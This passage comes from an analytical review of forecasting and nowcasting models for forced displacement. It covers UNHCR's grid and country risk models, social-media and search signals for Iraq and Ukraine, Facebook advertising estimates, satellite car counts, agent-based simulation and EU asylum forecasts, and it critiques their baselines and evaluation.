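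So many zeros make it hard to train a model to forecast numbers of people, since a forecast of zero everywhere would nearly always be right. UNHCR therefore forecasts three categories: 0 to 10 people, 11 to 500, and more than 500. The top category makes up less than 0.3 per cent of the data, or at most about 3,500 cell-months in almost 16 years, and many of these must come from the same wars.

The team tried gradient boosting and three neural networks. The boosted model uses more than 100 variables along with the cell's own counts for the previous 12 months. The networks use 11 variables but process up to 80 months of maps in order, so they can detect violence or flight that spreads from one cell to the next. A fifth model, the ensemble, is a weighted average of these four.

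Training normally gives every error the same weight, so large events are too rare to have much influence. For at least one of the networks, UNHCR increased the penalty for errors on large events, adjusting the size of the penalty by trial. The final system still misses large events more often than it predicts ones that don't happen.

### How well the grid model finds large events

UNHCR tested the models on data from 2024 and 2025, using the area under the precision-recall curve as its main score. A model can issue a few warnings that are mostly right, or many that catch more events but include more false alarms. The score averages precision, the share of warnings that are right, over this whole range. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of cases in the category, which is below 0.003 for large events.

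| Category and method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–500 people, no-change forecast | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 11–500 people, gradient boosting | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| More than 500, no-change forecast | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| More than 500, gradient boosting | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| More than 500, ensemble | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Every method, including the no-change forecast, scored above 0.99 for 0 to 10 people. For large events six months ahead, the ensemble scored more than twice as high as the no-change forecast.

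That comparison exaggerates the gain. The score measures how well a model ranks cells from most to least risky, but the no-change forecast gives only a yes or no for each cell, so it cannot rank them. Ranking cells by their latest count, or by their average over the past year, would have been a fairer baseline and just as simple.

At six months, the no-change forecast, which repeats the last observation, would catch roughly 47 per cent of large events, judging from its published score of 0.22. For a yes-or-no rule, a score of this kind is roughly precision multiplied by recall. If the rule issues as many warnings as there are events, precision and recall are equal, so each is the square root of the score, or 0.47.

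UNHCR reports that its model correctly predicts more than 53 per cent of them up to six months in advance. The model's warnings should also be more reliable than the simple rule's, because it has fewer false alarms than misses. The improvement is real, but much smaller than it appears in the table. Across all three categories together, the ensemble barely beat the no-change forecast on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, with 0.757 against 0.756 at three months and 0.667 against 0.653 at six. These overall scores may be somewhat unreliable, because the precision-recall figures in the same table do not match the averages of the scores by category.

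The ensemble's lead may also be slightly overstated. UNHCR's technical brief says the team set the ensemble's weights on separate validation data, but the companion report says the team used the test data. If the companion report is right, the ensemble had an advantage it would not have in a live forecast.

UNHCR acknowledges that the models have difficulty predicting large events. This is partly because most spikes in the data last only one to three months. A surge that is visible when the team makes a six-month forecast has usually ended by the month the forecast covers, and the next one may not have begun. The model did best in Burundi, DR Congo and South Sudan, where neighbouring cells tend to have high displacement together and there are more past cases. It did worse around Lake Chad and in parts of West Africa, where the affected cells are more isolated.

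A "large event" can also be a continuation of existing displacement. If 600 people leave a cell in Darfur every month, each month counts as a large event, and a model can predict them all from the cell's recent history. UNHCR says the neural networks are good at capturing escalations from medium to high displacement, but gives no scores for these cases. Testing only the cells that were below 500 when the forecast was made would show whether the model can warn of a surge.

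In UNHCR's main example, forecasts made in August 2024 for February 2025 showed high risk in Darfur, Burkina Faso, eastern DR Congo and around Lake Chad, and closely matched what happened. But people had been fleeing several of these areas for years, so a map of actual displacement in August 2024 might have matched just as well.

### What the model found about climate

Adding climate data raised the score for large events by up to 5 per cent, mainly in East and West Africa. This is better evidence than a ranking of inputs, but the gain is small. A 5 per cent improvement on a score of 0.49 would add about 0.02.

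UNHCR also compared displacement from each cell with drought accumulated over the previous six years. The average correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. It was higher in some areas with a lot of displacement: 0.38 in Liptako-Gourma, 0.31 around Lake Chad and 0.28 in southwest Cameroon. In Darfur it was −0.11, so months with more displacement tended to have slightly less accumulated drought. UNHCR suggests that fertile land may itself be a cause of conflict there.

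The higher correlations are weak evidence that drought causes flight. A six-year total changes slowly, and on average it more than doubled between the early 2000s and 2018–2024. Displacement also rose over that period as new wars broke out. Any two series that rise over the same 25 years will correlate, whether or not one affects the other. A better test would remove the long-term trend, then compare unusually dry years with unusually wet ones in the same place.

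Temperature shows even less of a pattern. Liptako-Gourma, the Lake Chad area and Darfur have all had heavy displacement but warmed less than the region as a whole. UNHCR treats climate as one pressure that can affect conflict through harvests, food supplies and competition for land, and does not claim a direct causal link. That view is reasonable, but if climate affects displacement through conflict and hunger, a model that already has data on both may gain little from rainfall data. The seasonal pattern may be more useful for planning, since displacement now peaks more sharply between February and May, before planting, when food stocks are low.

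### Two kinds of country risk

Henningsen (2025), in *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement*, describes a UNHCR model that goes well beyond Africa. It covers 219 countries and territories of origin and gives each a monthly risk, one, three and six months ahead. It keeps apart two risks that the grid model combines:

- A significant flow is a month in which the number of people fleeing abroad is above a set level. Henningsen tests four levels, from 2,000 to 25,000 people a year, divided into monthly amounts. The lowest is about 167 people a month.
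- A sudden increase is a month that is above that level and also marks an upward break in the country's own record. A statistical program finds these breaks by looking for months when the average and the variability of the flow change.

The first target is a level and the second is a change. At the lowest threshold, about 3 per cent of country-months had sudden increases, 33 per cent were high without a sudden increase, and 64 per cent were below the threshold.

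The flow figures come from UNHCR's nowcasts, which combine registrations and government statistics with estimates from another model, so some of the outcomes are themselves predictions. The 95 inputs cover conflict, the economy, food prices, politics, population and natural hazards. Most date from the time of the forecast, but for conflict Henningsen uses another group's forecast for the target month, and found that this worked better than past conflict alone. The program condenses the inputs into five combined measures before applying gradient boosting.

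#### Why a high score can mean little

A hypothetical set of 1,000 country-months shows how much of this a forecaster could predict from last month's status alone. Its totals nearly match Henningsen's shares.

| Last month | Sudden increase | High, no sudden increase | Below threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above threshold | 18 | 324 | 18 | 360 |
| Below threshold | 12 | 11 | 617 | 640 |
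| Total | 30 | 335 | 635 | 1,000 |

A no-change forecast predicts a significant flow wherever there was one the month before. Of its 360 predictions of a significant flow, 342 are correct, a precision of 95 per cent. There were 365 significant flows in total, so its recall is 94 per cent. Nearly all of these correct predictions are for countries that people flee every month. The forecast never predicts a sudden increase, so it misses all 30 sudden increases.

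Henningsen's main score is log loss, which penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what then happened, so lower is better. The model scored 0.26 one month ahead at the lowest threshold. A forecast that gave every country the average risks of 3, 33 and 64 per cent would score 0.76, so the model clearly tells countries apart. But in the invented example, a forecaster who knew only last month's status and how often each status led to each outcome would also score 0.26. Henningsen compares the model only with always guessing the most common category, so readers cannot tell how much of its score comes from countries keeping the same status from month to month.

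Persistence could also explain why the scores get only slightly worse as the forecast horizon lengthens, from 0.26 at one month to 0.31 at six. For most of the past decade, people who study Syria or Afghanistan could have predicted a significant flow six months ahead from the ongoing crisis alone. Henningsen instead takes the stability of the scores as a sign that warning signals last.

The scores improve at higher thresholds, to between 0.17 and 0.19 for 25,000 people a year. Henningsen concludes that larger crises leave clearer traces in the data, which may be true, but log loss also tends to fall whenever an outcome becomes rarer. If the shares were 1, 9 and 90 per cent, an unskilled forecast that gave every country the average risks would score 0.36 instead of 0.76.

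#### Sudden increases

In *Early Warning for Forced Displacement*, Henningsen and Del Panta (2023) tested an earlier annual version of the model on refugee flows in 2021. Its developers marked this version as work in progress. The test shows the difference between the two targets in real data.

| What happened | Model: sudden increase | Model: high, no sudden increase | Model: below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
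| Sudden increase | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| High, no sudden increase | 2 | 63 | 9 |
| Below threshold | 0 | 4 | 102 |

The model flagged 72 of the 81 significant flows, with four false alarms. It identified none of the seven sudden increases, and its two warnings of a sudden increase were both wrong. A similar model for flows within countries missed all five sudden increases. The refugee model did place the seven among the countries with high flows, so an analyst would at least have had them on a list of 76 countries.

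By far the most important input was the number of refugees a country already had abroad. This number helps predict whether people will keep leaving, but is of little use for predicting when many more will start to leave. As in Foresight, most of the other inputs, such as income or civil liberties, change too slowly to signal a surge.

The 2023 team tried to make up for the shortage of sudden increases by blending the features of real cases to create artificial ones, until all three categories were about the same size. The average error per category was 7 per cent in training and 40 per cent in the test. Henningsen and Del Panta attribute the gap to overfitting, probably caused by the artificial cases.

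The 2025 model may do better because it uses monthly data, conflict forecasts for the target month and a different way of combining probabilities. Henningsen does not report how many sudden increases it correctly predicted. UNHCR's brief on the grid model gives an accuracy of over 80 per cent for sudden increases, but that figure does not appear in Henningsen's paper. The closest figure there is a c-statistic above 0.79. The c-statistic is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case in a category a higher risk than a randomly chosen case outside it.

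This is the best evidence that the model can anticipate change. In the invented example, last month's status alone would give a c-statistic of about 0.62 for sudden increases. But even a good ranking produces many false alarms when events are this rare. With a c-statistic of 0.79 and risk scores that follow bell curves, catching half of the 30 sudden increases would produce roughly 120 false alarms, so only one warning in nine would be right.

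The predicted probabilities of sudden increases are also less reliable than they first appear. At the lowest threshold, the predicted risk differed from the actual frequency by 10 percentage points on average. Henningsen describes the overall calibration as strong, but sudden increases occur only about 3 per cent of the time. Assigning every country a 3 per cent risk would produce almost no calibration error, though it would not distinguish between countries. Henningsen warns, however, that the model is overconfident when it assigns a high risk of a sudden increase, and that agencies could misallocate resources if they took those figures at face value.

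The test was also small, covering March to June 2024 and including only about 26 sudden increases if these made up 3 per cent of cases. Henningsen recommends using the index to support analysts, not to trigger action automatically. For significant flows, the index may add little to what analysts already know. Its warnings of sudden increases are usually wrong, so they could justify a phone call to the country office but hardly a shipment of tents.

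## Iraq and Ukraine: social media, searches and news as inputs

Official displacement figures can arrive weeks or months late, and in the first days of a war there may be none at all. People who are about to flee often search for a route or post about shelling, and most carry a phone, so they leave traces online almost at once. The World Bank's model for Uganda uses the language of news and social media, but the Bank has not published a test of what this adds.

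Most models built on such traces produce nowcasts. Forecasting is harder because it needs a signal that changes before people leave.

### Iraq: how posts become a signal

In 2019, Singh, Wahedi and colleagues at Georgetown University published *Blending Noisy Social Media Signals with Traditional Movement Variables to Predict Forced Migration*. They estimated how many families moved from one location to another in Iraq during the war with Islamic State. Their data ran from January 2015 to December 2017, according to Migration Data Portal's *Collecting data from conflict zones by using social media and newspaper data*.

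The team's later summary, Singh, Donato and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Meaningful Indirect Indicators of Migration for Different Conflicts*, and Georgetown University's *Research Methods* explain how they turned text into numbers:

1. Migration researchers list the reasons why people move. The scheme in Georgetown University's *Drivers of Movement* has sixteen, including the economy, politics, the weather and a household's own resources.
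2. Research assistants choose words and hashtags for each reason. By 2020 they had about 740 Arabic words.
3. A program counts the matching posts for each place and period. The researchers call this count "buzz". They also extract events from newspapers and classify the feelings that people express.
4. The researchers check whether the buzz follows what it is supposed to represent. In Iraq, talk about violence was a reasonable early indicator of the number of deaths.
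5. They add the buzz to conventional variables in a hierarchical Bayesian model, which lets places share information while allowing for differences between them. They then compare the estimates with records of actual movement.

Singh and colleagues report that adding the online and news variables "maintains or improves predictive accuracy over traditional variables alone". Migration Data Portal reports only that accuracy improved, which overstates the result, because "maintains" means that the extra data made no difference in some tests. The summary does not give the size of the gains in the others. Arabic posts predicted movement better than English ones, which is plausible because far more of the people at risk would have written in Arabic.

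If online talk about violence is mainly a proxy for deaths, it should help most where nobody records the deaths. Where a database already lists the dates and locations of attacks, online data are useful only if they improve predictions beyond what the database allows. In Iraq, conflict locations alone are quite informative. Ruiz (2026), in *War and internal displacement*, found that displaced people were concentrated within 20 miles of the fighting, most densely within 2 miles, and that the effect disappeared beyond 70 miles. Displaced people tended to settle in populated areas within 5 miles of a main road. Ruiz points out that conflict data are commonly available when a new war starts. A rule based on distance and roads is therefore a useful baseline for any model that uses tweets.

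#### Too many signals

Sixteen reasons with several kinds of measurement each produce a large number of variables, and many of them are noise. Wycoff, Arab and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Bayesian Lasso via a Variable-Coefficient ℓ1 Penalty*, developed a method for discarding most of them and applied it to about a year of the Iraqi war. It chooses the weights $\beta_p$ that minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) + \tau \sum_{p} \lambda_p\,|\beta_p|$$

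The first term, $\mathcal{L}(\beta)$, measures how badly the model fits. The second is a penalty that grows with each weight, and $\tau$ sets its overall strength. A signal that improves the fit by less than its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. The lasso, the usual version of this method, applies the same penalty to every signal, so it also shrinks the weights of the useful ones. Wycoff and colleagues let the program learn a separate penalty $\lambda_p$ for each signal. This makes the model easier to interpret, but a signal that happened to rise before one large offensive could still get a nonzero weight.

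Newspapers can be used instead of social media where few people post. *Predicting Forced Population Displacement Using News Article* (Green and Blanford, 2020) used more than 680,000 articles on Syria and Iraq from January 2012 to June 2017. A program grouped words that often appear together into topics. The researchers extracted "signals of violence" from these topics and used them alongside UNHCR's monthly refugee figures.

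The Georgetown team next studied Venezuela, for which it had to compile new lists of about 815 Spanish and 850 Portuguese words, largely by hand. Few records of Venezuelans' movements existed, so the team planned a survey to check its estimates. Online data may arrive quickly, but modellers still need counts of displaced people to interpret a rise in posts.

### Ukraine: a planning figure passed within a month

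UNHCR planned for about 4 million refugees when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Border posts recorded about 4.45 million departures in the first 30 days (Mehrab, Stundal and colleagues, 2024, *An agent-based framework to study forced migration*). After two months, there were nearly 6 million refugees (Leasure, Kashyap and colleagues, 2023, *Nowcasting Daily Population Displacement in Ukraine through Social Media Advertising Data*). By 5 September, UNHCR estimated that more than 7 million people had fled (Minora, Belmonte and colleagues, *The potential of Facebook's Social Connectedness Index to anticipate displacement patterns*).

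The planning figure was therefore at least 43 per cent below the September estimate. The comparison is rough, because departures include people who soon returned and the later figures may count them differently. *Where have Ukrainian refugees gone* (González-Leonardo, Neville and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of over 5.9 million for early April 2024, still well above the plan.

The planners were much closer than the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model, which forecast fewer than a million displaced people in total. But a country that prepares beds for 4 million people will be seriously short if 6 million come. Online data would be most valuable if planners could use them to correct such a plan within days.

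### Forecasting refugee flows from posts and searches

The Georgetown team tried to predict refugee flows from Ukraine into Poland, Hungary and Slovakia over the first six months of the war. Wycoff, Singh and colleagues published the work in *The digital trail of Ukraine's 2022 refugee exodus* (2024), and Singh, Donato and colleagues summarise it in the slides *Forced Migration from Ukraine*.

The researchers compared Twitter, Google searches, newspapers, ACLED and GDELT, a database that automatically codes news from around the world. Their Ukrainian keywords included phrases such as "I am leaving" and "taking train to", along with words for rockets, food shortages, hospitals and money. UNHCR's flow data served as the outcome. The basic model is:

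$$\mathbb{E}[\log y_t] = z_t'\beta + \delta_{d(t)}$$

- $y_t$ is the number of people who cross on day $t$.
- $z_t$ holds the online signals, each averaged over a window of days and shifted by a chosen lag.
- $\beta$ holds the weight of each signal.
- $\delta_{d(t)}$ adjusts for the day of the week.

This is a true forecast only if the lag is longer than the reach of the window. A window centred three days before the crossing and reaching five days in either direction includes posts from up to two days after the crossing, which can help to reconstruct the flow but not to forecast it.

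The best predictors changed as the war went on. Early on, they were the negative tone of news in GDELT and newspaper coverage of health. Later, they included the previous week's average flow and searches related to food shortages. Google searches were generally the best online source for nowcasting flows and explaining them afterwards. Singh and colleagues conclude that a simple model using the previous week's average was reasonable for Ukraine once the initial wave had passed. Plain averages had done similarly well in Somalia.

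Online data might therefore improve a forecast only in the first weeks, and the evidence for those weeks is weak. The team compared around twenty signals in a single crisis, in which displacement rose steeply and then subsided. Almost anything that jumped with the invasion and then faded, such as television audiences or the price of petrol, would fit that curve, so health news may have ranked first partly by luck. A fairer test would apply the signal, lag and window that worked best in Ukraine, unchanged, to the next war.

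The weights in $\beta$ also have to come from past flows, and on the first day of a war there are none. The modeller can estimate the weights after a week or two, but by then last week's average is also available.

#### When attention follows events

People search for "border crossing" because they intend to leave, because a relative is leaving or because they have just watched the news. If most searches come from people watching the news, the signal rises with displacement or after it, so it can support a nowcast but not an early warning. The Georgetown slides sort signals by whether they lead or lag the flow, which is the right way to check for this problem, but a signal that leads in one crisis may not lead in another.

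Search data from Google Trends are hard to interpret because they give an index instead of the number of searches, and show no result when interest falls below a threshold that Google does not disclose. *Forced Migration and Information-Seeking Behavior on Wikipedia* (2025) examines page views as an alternative, because anyone can download Wikipedia's absolute daily counts.

### A daily nowcast from Facebook advertising figures

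Facebook shows advertisers how many active users of a given age and sex are in an area. Leasure and colleagues collected these figures every day from 25 February to 1 July 2022 for Ukraine's oblasts, the country's main regions. They combined the figures with prewar population estimates and daily counts of people crossing the border. Their system estimates each region's current population but does not forecast future population.

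For region $i$ on day $t$, the estimate is:

$$\hat{N}_{i,t} = \theta_t \, \frac{F_{i,t}}{\psi_i}, \qquad \psi_i = \frac{F_{i,0}}{N_{i,0}}$$

Here $F_{i,t}$ is the number of active users, $N_{i,0}$ is the pre-war population, and $\psi_i$ is the share of that population who used Facebook at the start. Dividing by $\psi_i$ scales the users up to the whole population. The factor $\theta_t$ adjusts every region by the same proportion so that the national total equals the pre-war population minus net departures across the border. The researchers calculated this separately for each age group and sex.

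An invented country with two regions shows how this works. Suppose that 80,000 more people have left the country than entered it.

| | East | West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population before the war | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Facebook users before | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Facebook users now | 50,000 | 110,000 | 160,000 |
| Estimate before adjustment | 500,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,600,000 |
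| Estimate after adjustment (× 1.2) | 600,000 | 1,320,000 | 1,920,000 |

The method puts the east's loss at 400,000 people and the west's gain at 320,000.

Uneven use of Facebook has little effect on the estimates if users and non-users leave a region at the same rate. Users' movements then reveal the region's population loss even if only a tenth of its people have an account. The estimates will be wrong if people with smartphones find it easier to flee, or if Facebook use changes in one region and not in others.

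#### How good the nowcast was

In Ukraine, Leasure and colleagues estimated that 5.3 million people were away from their home region by 14 March, rising to a peak of 6.2 million on 21 June. Kyiv city lost nearly two-thirds of its population in less than three weeks. In mid-March, IOM estimated from a telephone survey of 2,000 people that there were 6.48 million IDPs, and the UN adopted this figure in place of an earlier one of about 1.6 million. Leasure and colleagues say the agreement between the two methods helped build confidence in that decision, which is a more direct influence on an official figure than most displacement models have had.

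The two totals do not measure the same thing, however. To get a national figure, the researchers added up the losses of every region that lost people. In the invented example this gives 400,000, although 80,000 of them went abroad and only 320,000 are displaced inside the country. The 5.3 million must therefore include many refugees, although the paper describes it as internal displacement. It also leaves out people who moved within their own region, whom a survey can count. The first difference raises the total and the second lowers it, so the match between the two totals is weaker confirmation than it appears. The paper gives no error for individual regions, because no other source had comparable figures.

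A smaller problem is that the baseline dates from 25 February, a day after the invasion began, because Facebook's advertising tool provides no past figures. Anyone who had already fled from Kyiv to Lviv counted as a resident of Lviv if Facebook had updated their location.

The estimates for Kherson may reflect internet outages rather than displacement. According to the model, more than 528,000 people, or 52 per cent of the population, had left by 14 May, and 522,000 of them had returned by 17 May. In early June the estimate rose sharply for no known reason, then fell by 583,000 in six days. Leasure and colleagues suggest that people tried to flee in May and that Russian roadblocks turned them back. A temporary loss of internet access would produce the same pattern, and seems at least as likely as half a million people leaving and returning within a week. In Donetsk and Luhansk, Facebook use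 dropped to zero on 12 March, which the researchers attributed to damaged infrastructure.

An outage distorts the estimates for other regions too. If the users missing from the east in the invented example had only lost their connection, the method would still estimate 400,000 departures and assign most of those people to the west. An aid agency might then send supplies to the west for people who are still in the east.

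### Phones, websites and cars

Phone locations can provide more detail than Facebook's regional counts. *Producing population-level estimates of internal displacement in Ukraine* (2025) applies a similar correction to GPS data from 25 million devices over the first year of the invasion and reports results consistent with the Facebook estimates. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods depend on phones that stay connected, so they could share the same errors during a blackout.

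*The potential of Facebook advertising data for understanding flows of people* (2022) compares the number of Ukrainian-speaking Facebook users in EU countries with official statistics from before the war. The correlation was 0.93, which shows that Facebook data could be used to locate the established diaspora. The evidence for new refugees is weaker because the researchers checked only Poland and Hungary, where the Facebook trends resembled UNHCR's arrival figures.

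Visits to Ukrainian websites have the same weakness. *Using Internet Measurements to Map the 2022 Ukrainian Refugee Crisis* (2022) reports that about 6.1 million Ukrainian citizens already lived abroad in June 2020. Heavy traffic from a country may therefore be a poor measure of recent arrivals. Changes over time are more informative, and the researchers used the share of each country's searches that went to Google's Ukrainian site. In Germany this was 0.07 per cent in May 2022. Existing communities may still help with forecasting, since people often flee to places where they know someone. Minora and colleagues use Facebook friendships between regions to help predict where refugees will go.

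#### Counting cars from space

Satellites can observe places that have no network and no enumerators. Rufener and colleagues (2024) used them to estimate internal displacement in Ukraine by counting cars. They reasoned that many people flee by car, so there should be fewer cars in the cities people leave and more in the cities where they arrive.

In *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring*, Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to Syria, using a detector trained on more than 100,000 labelled vehicles from the Middle East. They reported that it found 68 per cent of the vehicles in test images and that 89 per cent of its detections were correct. An older detector found only 20 per cent of the vehicles. The team then ran the new detector on 1,818 images of 28 Syrian cities taken between 2009 and 2023.

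A detector that misses a third of the cars can still measure the percentage change between two dates correctly if the share it misses stays constant. But if it found 68 per cent of cars on a clear day and 60 per cent in haze, the count would fall by 12 per cent even if nobody had left. In Aleppo, the count dropped in September 2017 because the images covered less of the city.

Al-Emadi and colleagues compared changes in the number of cars with reported displacement and found "plausible parallels". They did not calculate an error in people, which would require knowing how many people each missing car represents. That ratio depends on car ownership and access to fuel. The researchers consider cars a reasonable indicator in Ukraine but a poor one where people flee on foot, as many Venezuelans did. Like the Facebook system, a car count is a nowcast at best, and it can be made only when a satellite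 passes over under a clear sky.

### Simulating the decision to leave

Mehrab and colleagues' agent-based model, ABSCIM, estimates how many people leave Ukraine, a number that early versions of Flee needed as an input. ABSCIM simulates about 46 million people in 19 million households, built to match Ukraine's actual population. It uses ACLED data on battles, explosions and attacks on civilians, but no online traces.

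Each attack affects an agent according to its intensity $I$, the time since it happened $\Delta T$ and its distance $\Delta S$:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{I}{(\Delta T)^{\tau} \times (\Delta S)^{\delta}}$$

If $\delta$ were 2, an explosion 10 kilometres away would have four times the impact of the same explosion 20 kilometres away. The program adds up the impacts, carries over part of the previous day's total as memory, and converts the result into a chance of leaving. It averages the chances within each household and makes a random draw to decide whether the household leaves. A household may then change its decision if enough of its neighbours are leaving, or if very few are.

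Mehrab and colleagues' model estimated that 5.64 million refugees left Ukraine between 1 March and 6 May 2022, 9 per cent more than the 5.16 million recorded crossings. Its daily estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the recorded crossings. Mehrab and colleagues emphasise that the model takes no historical data as input, but they chose its settings by fitting it to the same border crossings. These results therefore show how closely the model can reproduce past crossings, but are only weak evidence of how well it forecasts.

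#### The two-week test

In a test closer to forecasting, the researchers ran the model for 22 April to 5 May, when border posts recorded about 650,000 departures. They ran it with the actual attacks and with three sets of simulated attacks.

| Conflict data | Attacks | Estimated refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks | – | 600,000 |
| Forecast: fighting continues as before | 759 | 833,000 |
| Scenario: new offensive from Belarus | 1,034 | 829,000 |
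| Scenario: Ukrainian offensive at Kherson | 1,073 | 830,000 |

The estimate was about 8 per cent too low when the model used the recorded attacks, which nobody could have known in advance. It was 28 per cent too high when the model used the conflict forecast, and that error is a better guide to live performance. Even this test is lenient, because the border data used to set up the model ran until 15 May and so included the two test weeks. The paper compares the model with a basic regression, but the previous week's average would have been a harder baseline to beat, given how well it did in the Georgetown study.

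Officials also could not use the scenarios to estimate how many more beds a new invasion from the north would require. Such an invasion would increase the number of attacks by more than a third, yet the model predicts slightly fewer refugees in total. The scenarios do differ, however, in where the refugees come from.

Part of this may be because people who have fled in the model can neither move again nor return home. By 21 April, 23.6 million people in the model had left their homes, just over half the population. IOM's 6.48 million IDPs and the nearly 6 million refugees total about 12.5 million, roughly half as many. In Korostenskyi, a district near Belarus, only a quarter of the model's households remained, so a new offensive there could displace few people. If the model emptied such districts too quickly, it would underestimate flight from the places closest to the fighting. It could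 still match border crossings well, because they count only people who left the country.

### Language models as readers

Keyword counts miss relevant posts that don't contain the keywords, and they include posts that use the keywords for another reason. A language model can classify a post by its meaning. Al-Emadi and colleagues tested this on tweets from the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria. They gave Mistral-NeMo, a multilingual language model from 2024, a short instruction without examples, and compared it with keyword matching on 500 tweets about Türkiye.

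| Type of post | Keywords: precision | Keywords: recall | Language model: precision | Language model: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 49% | 24% | 55% | 48% |
| Missing people | 100% | 2% | 52% | 99% |
| Shelter needed or offered | 100% | 20% | 73% | 40% |
| All three | 58% | 13% | 54% | 72% |

The language model found more than five times as many of the relevant posts as keywords did, with slightly lower precision. Its F1 score was 0.62, against 0.21 for keywords. A longer instruction that described each category lowered the score to 0.56, because the model became too strict. Newer language models would probably do better.

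This is a large improvement in sorting posts, but the test did not measure displacement. Nearly half of the posts the model selected were irrelevant, and it missed 60 per cent of the posts about shelter, which are probably the most useful for estimating how many people have lost their homes. A constant error rate would matter little for following a trend, but the trend could be wrong if the rate changed as people began to discuss the disaster differently.

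*Understanding the role of sentiment and emotion for predicting forced displacement* (2025) covers almost 2 million posts on X about Ukraine, Sudan and Venezuela. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Social media sentiment can predict when people move during crises*, sentiment was a more reliable signal than specific emotions. This helps in choosing inputs, but an aid agency would also need to know whether sentiment improves forecasts that already use recent arrivals and conflict data. The same question applies to the proposal by Flee's developers to have AI update their maps from news and satellite images. The decisive test would be to run one forecasting model twice over the same months, once with the signals that a language model extracts and once without them.

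### Who is missing and who controls the data

Facebook had no advertising figures for Crimea, and few people in Donetsk and Luhansk used it even before the invasion. Many Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine preferred the social network VKontakte. Facebook also has no data on children under 13, so Leasure and colleagues estimated the number of children from the number of women aged 20 to 49. If mothers were more likely to leave than women without children, this method would overestimate how many children remained in a region under attack.

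Researchers at the University of Helsinki found that the number of active Twitter users in major Ukrainian regions began to fall in January, before the invasion, and kept falling after it. A drop in posts might mean that people had fled, lost power or decided to stay quiet. Lemoine-Rodríguez (2024) studied people who left Ukraine and sensibly limits the findings to active Twitter users.

Companies can also withdraw the data at any time. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, which makes it hard to update models like the one for Iraq. Meta's terms prevented Leasure and colleagues from publishing their raw figures, and nobody can collect them again because Facebook's tool keeps no history. An agency that relies on such a source needs an agreement with the company before a crisis begins, and a fallback in case the company ends access.

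Privacy problems are harder to fix. Facebook users agreed to the use of their data for marketing, not for research or humanitarian work. Regional totals reveal little about any one person, but an army could use them to find where civilians have gathered or which way they are moving. Leasure et al. relied on UN colleagues to help judge what was safe to release. They would like to map displaced people in 100-metre squares, which would help deliver food and medical care. A map that detailed could also help someone block an escape route or attack a shelter, so the most detailed estimates may have to be shared only with the few people who need them.

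## Asylum applications in Europe

Most Ukrainians who fled to the EU never applied for asylum, because the EU gave them temporary protection instead. About 4.5 million people held that status in the EU+ (the EU, Norway and Switzerland) at the end of 2025, according to the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA. Asylum applications, the figure European governments most often forecast, therefore almost entirely omit one of the largest displacements in recent European history. At least 13 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, regularly forecast asylum applications, according to the OECD's *Current state of play*.

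### What a count of applications measures

An asylum application starts a legal procedure, and a person may file it weeks or years after fleeing. Whether fighting leads to applications in Europe also depends on which routes are open. Melachrinos, Carammia and Wilkin (2023), in *An innovative framework for analysing asylum-related migration*, explain that fighting in Syria led directly to more applications until the EU and Türkiye agreed in 2016 to stop irregular crossings. After that, fighting in Syria might drive more people to Türkiye but not to the EU, while fighting in Libya could still drive people straight to Italy or Malta. During the COVID-19 pandemic, applications fell even though more people needed protection.

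The way asylum offices operate also affects the application count. Offices can register only a limited number of people each week, which caps the figures during a surge, and the figures drop when offices close at Christmas. After the 2016 agreement, border guards detected about 1,430 Afghans a month at the EU's borders, down from 26,700. Total applications roughly halved, but the drop showed only about six months later, partly because the offices were still working through a backlog.

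Forecasters have much better data in Europe than in Somalia or Yemen. National authorities send the EUAA provisional weekly counts for each nationality, which in 2019 were only 6 per cent below the official totals. But the weekly counts cover procedures rather than people, and Melachrinos and colleagues warn that nobody can yet follow a case from one country to another.

### A separate model for each pair of countries

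*Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale* (Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin, 2022) describes the best-documented system. Two of the three researchers had worked at the EU's asylum agency by the time they designed it. The system forecasts how many people of one nationality will apply for asylum in one European country over the next four weeks. It fits a separate model for each combination of nationality and receiving country, because the factors that predict Syrian applications in Germany may not predict Venezuelan applications in Spain.

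The models draw on five kinds of data:

- events in countries of origin and transit, from the news database GDELT
- Google searches there for 17 topics, such as "passport", "refugee" and "Germany"
- detections of illegal border crossings on each main route into the EU
- recognition rates, meaning the share of asylum decisions that grant protection
- past applications

The researchers chose 240 types of event and weighted each by its likely effect on displacement. For example, ethnic cleansing has a large weight towards more displacement, while a ceasefire has a small weight towards less. For each week, they added up the weighted events in each of five categories, such as conflict and the economy.

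Each week, the system goes through the same steps for every pair:

1. It looks for the time lag at which each input correlates most strongly with applications. Searches for "visa" might matter most eight weeks before people apply, for instance.
2. It trains a model on the past 12 months and discards inputs that do not help.
3. It forecasts the remaining inputs for the next four weeks, except where the lag is long enough to use values that are already known.
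4. It puts these values into the model to forecast applications.

For the second step, the researchers used an elastic net, a linear regression with two penalties. It chooses the weights $\beta_p$ that minimise:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_p \beta_p x_{ip}\right)^2+\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_p\beta_p^2+\alpha\sum_p|\beta_p|\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the number of applications in week $i$, and $x_{ip}$ is the value of input $p$. The last term is the lasso penalty, which Wycoff and colleagues adapted for Iraq. If searches for "passport" and "visa" rise and fall together, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, more or less arbitrarily. The squared penalty spreads the weight between them. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which mixes the two penalties, and reselected their overall strength $\lambda$ automatically every week.

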